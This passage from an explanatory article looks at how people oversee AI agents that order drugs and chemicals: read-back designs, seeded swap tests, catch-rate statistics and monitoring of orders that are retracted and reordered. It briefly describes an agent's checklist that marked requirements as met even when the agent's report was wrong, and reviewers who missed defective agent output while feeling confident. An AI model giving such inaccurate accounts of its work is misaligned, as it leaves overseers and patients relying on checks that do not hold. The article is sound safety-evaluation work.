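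For drugs, suppose that 10 of the 10,000 orders contain a substitution, and that re-entry reduces substitutions by the same 41% as wrong-patient orders. Re-entry would prevent about four substitutions, with roughly 4.5 hours of typing for each one prevented. If the agent instead required re-entry only for the riskiest 200 orders, and these contained eight of the ten substitutions, it would prevent about three with 22 minutes of typing, or less than seven minutes for each. The eight-out-of-ten figure is invented, as in the earlier calculation, and the 41% comes from a different kind of error. But the time saving is so large that re-entry makes far more sense for selected orders than for every order.

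### From the wrong patient to the wrong substance

In both errors, someone knows which record they want but can end up with a similar one, and because the record is nearly always right, they have little reason to look closely. A user checking a read-back has one advantage over the doctors in these trials, because the user named the substance moments ago and should still remember it.

But a doctor can spot the wrong patient record from many facts, such as the patient's age, sex and reason for coming in, while someone ordering a drug may know little more than its name and strength. Initials work for patients because two people on a ward often have different ones, but clonidine and clonazepam share their first four letters. The hospital prompts also appeared before the doctor wrote any orders, whereas a read-back comes after the agent has done its work, when the user may be more eager to finish.

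It therefore seems reasonable to expect re-entry to catch more substitutions than a click, but not to expect a 41% reduction. How well it works will probably depend on which detail the user has to enter. That detail should differ between the record and its likeliest mix-ups, and the user should take it from memory or from their own documents, with the agent's value hidden until they have answered. Some examples:

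- For clonidine, the doctor states the form, which separates the tablet from the patch.
- For a refill, the patient types the name and strength from the box at home.
- For copper sulfate, the chemist types the formula weight from the bottle, and the software compares it with the record.
- For hydrogen peroxide, the chemist types the concentration from the protocol.

These are inferences from the patient studies, and nobody seems to have tested them. A user who doesn't know the detail should be able to say so, because a forced guess would be worse than no answer.

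### Choosing between two records

When two records fit the request, the agent can show both and make the user pick one. For "clonidine 0.1 mg", it could offer "tablet, swallowed" and "patch, changed weekly". Neither should be preselected, because a user in a hurry could accept the default with one click. Choosing between two records should make their difference harder to overlook than clicking "Confirm" under a single name, though no trial seems to have tested this for drugs or chemicals.

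A forced choice can also create errors, because a user who picks blindly between two records will be wrong half the time, whereas confirming a correct record without reading it does no harm. Suppose the agent asks users about 1,000 orders, and its first choice has a 4% chance of being wrong on each. With a single "Confirm" button and the 17% catch rate from Anthropic's testers, about 33 of the 40 wrong records would get through. If the agent instead offered two records, and 10% of users picked at random while the rest picked correctly, 50 orders would be wrong.

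Under these assumptions, a forced choice works better than a "Confirm" button once the agent's best guess has more than about a 6% chance of being wrong. If the two records are equally likely, the agent's first choice would be wrong 500 times in 1,000, and a "Confirm" button would let through about 415 of those errors. The forced choice would produce only 50. Below the 6% threshold, the agent should show one record and use another kind of reply, or ask again whenever the user picks the less likely option.

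If the agent always puts its best guess first, users will learn to click the first option, as the pilot of Flight 965 took the beacon at the top of the list. Varying the order prevents this habit but slows every choice. The agent also needs to offer "neither", because the right record may be missing. Many of the drug mix-ups in the Chicago study probably came from picking the wrong entry in a list, so the two options should be well separated on the screen, with the distinguishing field in large type.

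### Asking for the purpose before showing the record

An open question takes more effort to answer than a choice but gives the software more information to check. The agent can ask "What is this for?" before it displays anything, then compare the answer with the uses listed in the record. If a doctor says "high blood pressure" and the record is for clonazepam (Klonopin), the software can detect the conflict even if the doctor would have missed it. This also works when the doctor wrongly believes that Klonopin lowers blood pressure and would have approved the name on sight.

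The agent has to ask what the drug is for before showing its name, because a user who has already seen "clonazepam" might invent a reason for it, as people did for the photographs they had not chosen. If the original request included a purpose, the agent can use that and skip the question.

This too is an inference. The nearest evidence is from the Chicago hospital's alerts, which prompted doctors for a diagnosis after they had chosen a drug, so it can't show whether asking first would catch more errors. The method also fails for drugs with the same use, such as vincristine and vinblastine, and it will raise false alarms when a doctor prescribes a drug for an unlisted use. When there is a conflict, the agent should ask a further question rather than refuse.

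In a laboratory, a chemical's purpose rarely distinguishes it from another, so the agent would do better to ask the chemist for the CAS number in the protocol before showing the record.

### A second person's check

Hospitals often have two nurses check high-risk medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the original order without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "This is clonidine 0.1 mg, all right?" and the second checks that the medicine matches. The primed check is faster, but it creates the same expectation that makes controllers hear wrong read-backs as correct.

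Nurses at the Japanese hospital caught most of the recorded wrong drugs that pharmacists had missed, so a second check can help. But the study didn't compare independent checks with primed ones.

The case for independence therefore rests mostly on reasoning. If two people each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If the second person trusts the first, the combined miss rate stays near 10%.

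In an independent check of an agent's order, a second person receives the user's original words and finds the record themselves. The software then compares the identifier they chose with the agent's. If the agent and a pharmacist both receive "clonidine 0.1 mg" and one chooses the tablet while the other chooses the patch, the request was ambiguous, and the agent should ask the doctor to clarify.

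*Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes a hospital in Iran where a nurse verified and countersigned every order that a doctor entered, partly to catch drugs picked by mistake from a drop-down menu. A nurse could catch such a mistake after being at the bedside when the doctor decided on the treatment, but could judge only whether the order was plausible after seeing nothing but the screen.

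## Testing whether the read-back works

A clinic that introduces a read-back will soon know how often users approve it, how long they look at it and whether they like it, but none of this shows that they check the record. If one order in 1,000 contains a substitution, a doctor who catches every substitution will approve 99.9% of read-backs, while a doctor who never reads them will approve 100%. A lower approval rate isn't better evidence of checking, because the doctor may be rejecting correct records.

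Viewing time is weak evidence that a read-back works, since people can look at a screen while thinking about something else. In the New York emergency departments that forced doctors to pause, doctors who reported having the wrong patient had looked at the screen for only 0.7 seconds longer than average. Users may be satisfied only because the step is quick, and users who feel sure they would notice an error can be wrong.

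### Confident reviewers who missed errors

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a clearer display for Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up on the web. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged whether eight of the agent's answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person reviewed four answers in a display that listed the agent's steps with screenshots, and four in a new display that added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links to the evidence.

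When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) to 37 (77.1%). But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

Going by the published averages, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old display. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real benefit, and the researchers acknowledge the study's low statistical power. The checklist may have contributed to the false confidence, because it put a green check mark beside any requirement the agent reported as met, even if the report was wrong. A read-back that displays "matches your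 request" beside a drug's name could have the same effect.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

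Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results and missed 43. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required check, but the extra work often could not expose the defect, such as when they reran the example supplied with the task.

In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing the code on a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but testing it on a cancelled charge would not. Similarly, a doctor who carefully checks the strength on an order won't discover from that check that the drug is wrong if the right drug also comes in that strength.

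Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Eye movements did not reliably show whether someone had caught the defect. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when the researchers compared each rating with that person's usual one.

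The miss rates for checking code don't transfer to substances, because checking code takes minutes and a read-back takes seconds. The gap between confidence and performance is still a good reason to measure directly how often users catch errors.

### Running a seeded test

A seeded test places known substitutions among ordinary read-backs and counts how many the user catches. The substituted read-backs trigger no real action. Anthropic's swapped-prompt study used this method for dangerous commands. For drugs or chemicals, the designer first needs realistic pairs to swap. Good sources are past errors at the clinic or laboratory and the likely mix-ups used to decide which fields the read-back shows. The pairs should cover different kinds of error, such as a similar name, a wrong strength and a wrong form. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged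 from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a test with only one or two pairs could be badly misleading.

The software then replaces the record before it builds the read-back. If a doctor asks for clonidine and the test record is for clonazepam, every field on the screen should describe clonazepam. Changing only the name would leave "for high blood pressure" below the new name, a contradiction that a real substitution would not produce.

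A simulation with invented patients is the safest place to start. Users may take less care when nobody can come to harm, or more care because they know they are being studied, so a clinic may later want to test real ordering. In those tests, the ordering system itself must block the swapped record, rather than rely on the agent to do so. As soon as the user answers, the software should show the correct record and ask for a new answer, so that the patient still gets the intended drug. The clinic should exclude urgent orders. It should also test patients only in simulation, because someone renewing a prescription at home might close the app after seeing the false record and believe that their medicine had changed.

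The software should place swaps at random points both early and late in sessions, and record how many read-backs the user has already answered. Without late swaps, the test can't detect confirmation fatigue. A swap also shouldn't come straight after an obvious error, which may make users more alert than usual. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but it suggests the extra alertness can fade quickly.

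A catch means the user rejects or corrects a wrong record before approving it. The test must also count false rejections, in which the user rejects a correct record, because a user who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Suppose users of one display catch 60% of wrong records and reject 1% of correct ones, while users of another catch 70% and reject 8%. In 1,000 real orders with one wrong record among them, the second display would stop 0.1 more errors on average but cause about 70 more false rejections, so most clinics would be better off with the first.

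### Consent and users who expect a test

Staff should agree in advance to take part, but they don't need to know when the swaps will appear. A clinic might tell them that some read-backs over the next six months will contain deliberate errors, that none of these can reach a patient, and that managers will see only group results. An ethics committee should review the plan, especially if it involves real orders. The clinic should tell each user which records it swapped and whether they noticed the swaps. In a simulation this can wait until the end of the session, but with real orders it has to happen immediately.

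The consent and the explanation can make users more alert than usual. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Practice may explain part of the rise, but one participant said that the results had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". A clinic that tests too often will therefore measure how well people do when they expect a trick.

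Spacing out the swaps reduces this problem. With one swap in every 200 read-backs, a clinic needs 40,000 read-backs to collect 200 swaps. If 100 doctors take part, each answers 400 read-backs and sees two swaps. Comparing the doctors' responses to the first and second swaps gives some idea of how much the test has changed their behaviour. Even the results from the first swap may be too favourable, since the doctors know a test is under way.

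Regular testing might itself keep users alert. If so, the clinic could rely on the measured catch rate only while it kept testing.

### How many swaps are enough

Waiting for natural errors takes far longer. At one substitution per 1,000 orders, a clinic needs about 100,000 orders to collect 100 substitutions. Someone would also have to find the substitutions that users missed, perhaps by comparing every order with the original request.

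Suppose instead that users catch 27 of 200 seeded swaps, or 13.5%. The standard error is √(0.135 × 0.865 / 200), or about 0.024. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points on either side, so the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 9% to 18%. A more exact calculation gives 9% to 19%. This test is large enough to show that the read-back works badly, but too small to distinguish a 12% catch rate from a 16% one.

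Comparing two displays takes more swaps than many designers might expect. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists. If the two catch rates are p and q, the number of swaps for each display is roughly:

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For catch rates of 40% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94. Slightly different formulas give results closer to 100.

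| Catch rates to tell apart | Swaps needed for each display |
|---|---|
| 15% and 30% | About 120 |
| 40% and 50% | About 385 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 to 100 |
| 60% and 80% | About 80 |

These numbers are correct only if each answer is independent, and answers from one person who sees several swaps are not. For example, some of the people who compared 60-digit codes accepted every near match. To correct for this, the designer multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of swaps per user and r is how alike one user's answers are, from 0 to 1. With four swaps per user and an r of 0.3, the sample almost doubles, from 97 to about 185. Recruiting more users is therefore better than showing each user more swaps.

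If users catch all 60 swaps in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, because users who miss 5% of swaps would catch 60 in a row about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). To lower that limit to 1%, users would have to catch 300 swaps without a miss.

### Watching real orders with retract-and-reorder

A seeded test includes only the mix-ups its designer thought of, but real orders can reveal others. The hospital studies of photographs and re-entry counted wrong-patient orders with a method called retract-and-reorder, in which software flags an order that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10. Adelman and colleagues telephoned the clinicians involved and confirmed that 170 of 223 flagged events (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

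The method finds far more errors than staff members report. According to AHRQ's *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*, NewYork-Presbyterian received about six voluntary reports of wrong-patient orders a year, while the software identified 10,000 in one year. A clinic that counts only incident reports could easily conclude its read-back had solved the problem.

*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to extend the method to other errors. For a wrong drug, the software would look for a user who approves one drug, cancels it within 30 minutes, and orders a different drug for the same patient within the next 10 minutes. It is not yet known how many of these events would be real errors. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures* (Adelman, 2022) reports confirmation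 rates of 77% for wrong doses, 85% for wrong routes (such as by mouth instead of by injection) and 87% for wrong frequencies, but the wrong-drug version was still in development.

Interviews confirmed 77% of suspected wrong-patient orders when Adelman set a 10-minute limit for cancellation, but 64% when the limit was 30 minutes. A longer limit can still be worthwhile because it identifies more events, so a trial needs fewer orders. In Spector and colleagues' example for wrong frequencies, the shortest limits gave a 90% confirmation rate, but a trial would have needed about 130,000 orders. The longest limits gave 86% and would have needed about 61,000.

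A clinic adapting the method to drugs should therefore interview its own clinicians. Spector and colleagues contact the clinician within six hours, obtain consent and ask open questions about what happened. Two other clinicians then decide separately whether the event was an error. Some flagged events will be ordinary changes of plan, such as a switch made after a test result arrives or the pharmacy runs out of the first drug.

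The interviews can also correct wrong assumptions about causes. In earlier surveys and focus groups, wrong-patient orders had been blamed on clicking the name next to the right one. When researchers interviewed clinicians soon after the errors, this accounted for only 10.6% of them, while interruptions accounted for 80.6%. For a drug substitution, the interviewer should find out where the error began, because a user's slip and a wrong database record need different fixes.

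Software can list the most likely errors first. *Automated detection of wrong-drug prescribing errors* (2019) describes an algorithm that uses how similar the drug names are, how often the patient has received the drug, and whether a diagnosis justifies it. For an agent, it makes sense to also check whether the second drug was among the candidates the agent rejected. The Chicago researchers required similar names when they counted interceptions. Doing the same for an agent would miss cases where it confused two drugs with quite different names.

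The retract-and-reorder measure misses errors that nobody notices, that somebody notices too late, or that a different person corrects. A drop in flagged events could therefore mean that users are making fewer errors or that they are noticing fewer of them.

The read-back's log, combined with a count of orders that users cancel soon after approving them, can set an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose that in a year users correct 40 wrong drugs at the read-back and cancel another 20 shortly after approving them. The catch rate is then at most 40 out of 60, or 67%. If another 40 errors went unnoticed, the true rate was 40%. Only a seeded test or an independent check of the orders can show how far the true rate is below the limit.

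### Setting the rule before the results arrive

The clinic should decide in advance which results will change the read-back, because it is easy to explain away a bad result once everyone has got used to a system. These are reasonable responses to the most likely findings:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Users catch swaps early in a session but miss them later | Ask less often and keep read-backs for riskier orders |
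| Users miss swaps both early and late | Change the display or the reply; more read-backs would not help |
| Users miss one kind of pair, such as two salts of a drug | Make the distinguishing field larger, or have the user enter it |
| Users often reject correct records | Find out which name or detail they expected, and show it |
| Users often cancel and replace orders that had no read-back | Add read-backs for orders of that kind |
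| An independent check finds no substitution in 3,000 orders of one kind | Consider dropping the read-back for them, unless a mistake could cause serious harm |

The 3,000 in the last row comes from the same reasoning as the 60 swaps. If there are no errors in 3,000 orders, the true error rate is probably below one in 1,000.

Utah's prescribing pilot for acne is an example of a rule set in advance. Bruce reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company's proposal and safety protocol part of the contract, which lasts 12 months from the service's launch. It also states that it is not an endorsement by the state.

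An earlier Utah pilot for renewals has a similar rule. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe that class on its own, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately makes sense because a system that handles blood pressure drugs well may still confuse two inhalers.

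These thresholds are numbers of patients or prescriptions, and they are small for detecting rare errors. If each of the first 100 acne patients receives one prescription and the physician finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be about 0.6%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the first 100 prescriptions would contain no errors about 90% of the time.

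The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If physicians catch only half, the limit after 100 patients doubles to about 6%. Adding deliberate errors to a few prescriptions during the first stage would measure how often physicians catch them, before the rule allows them to check less.
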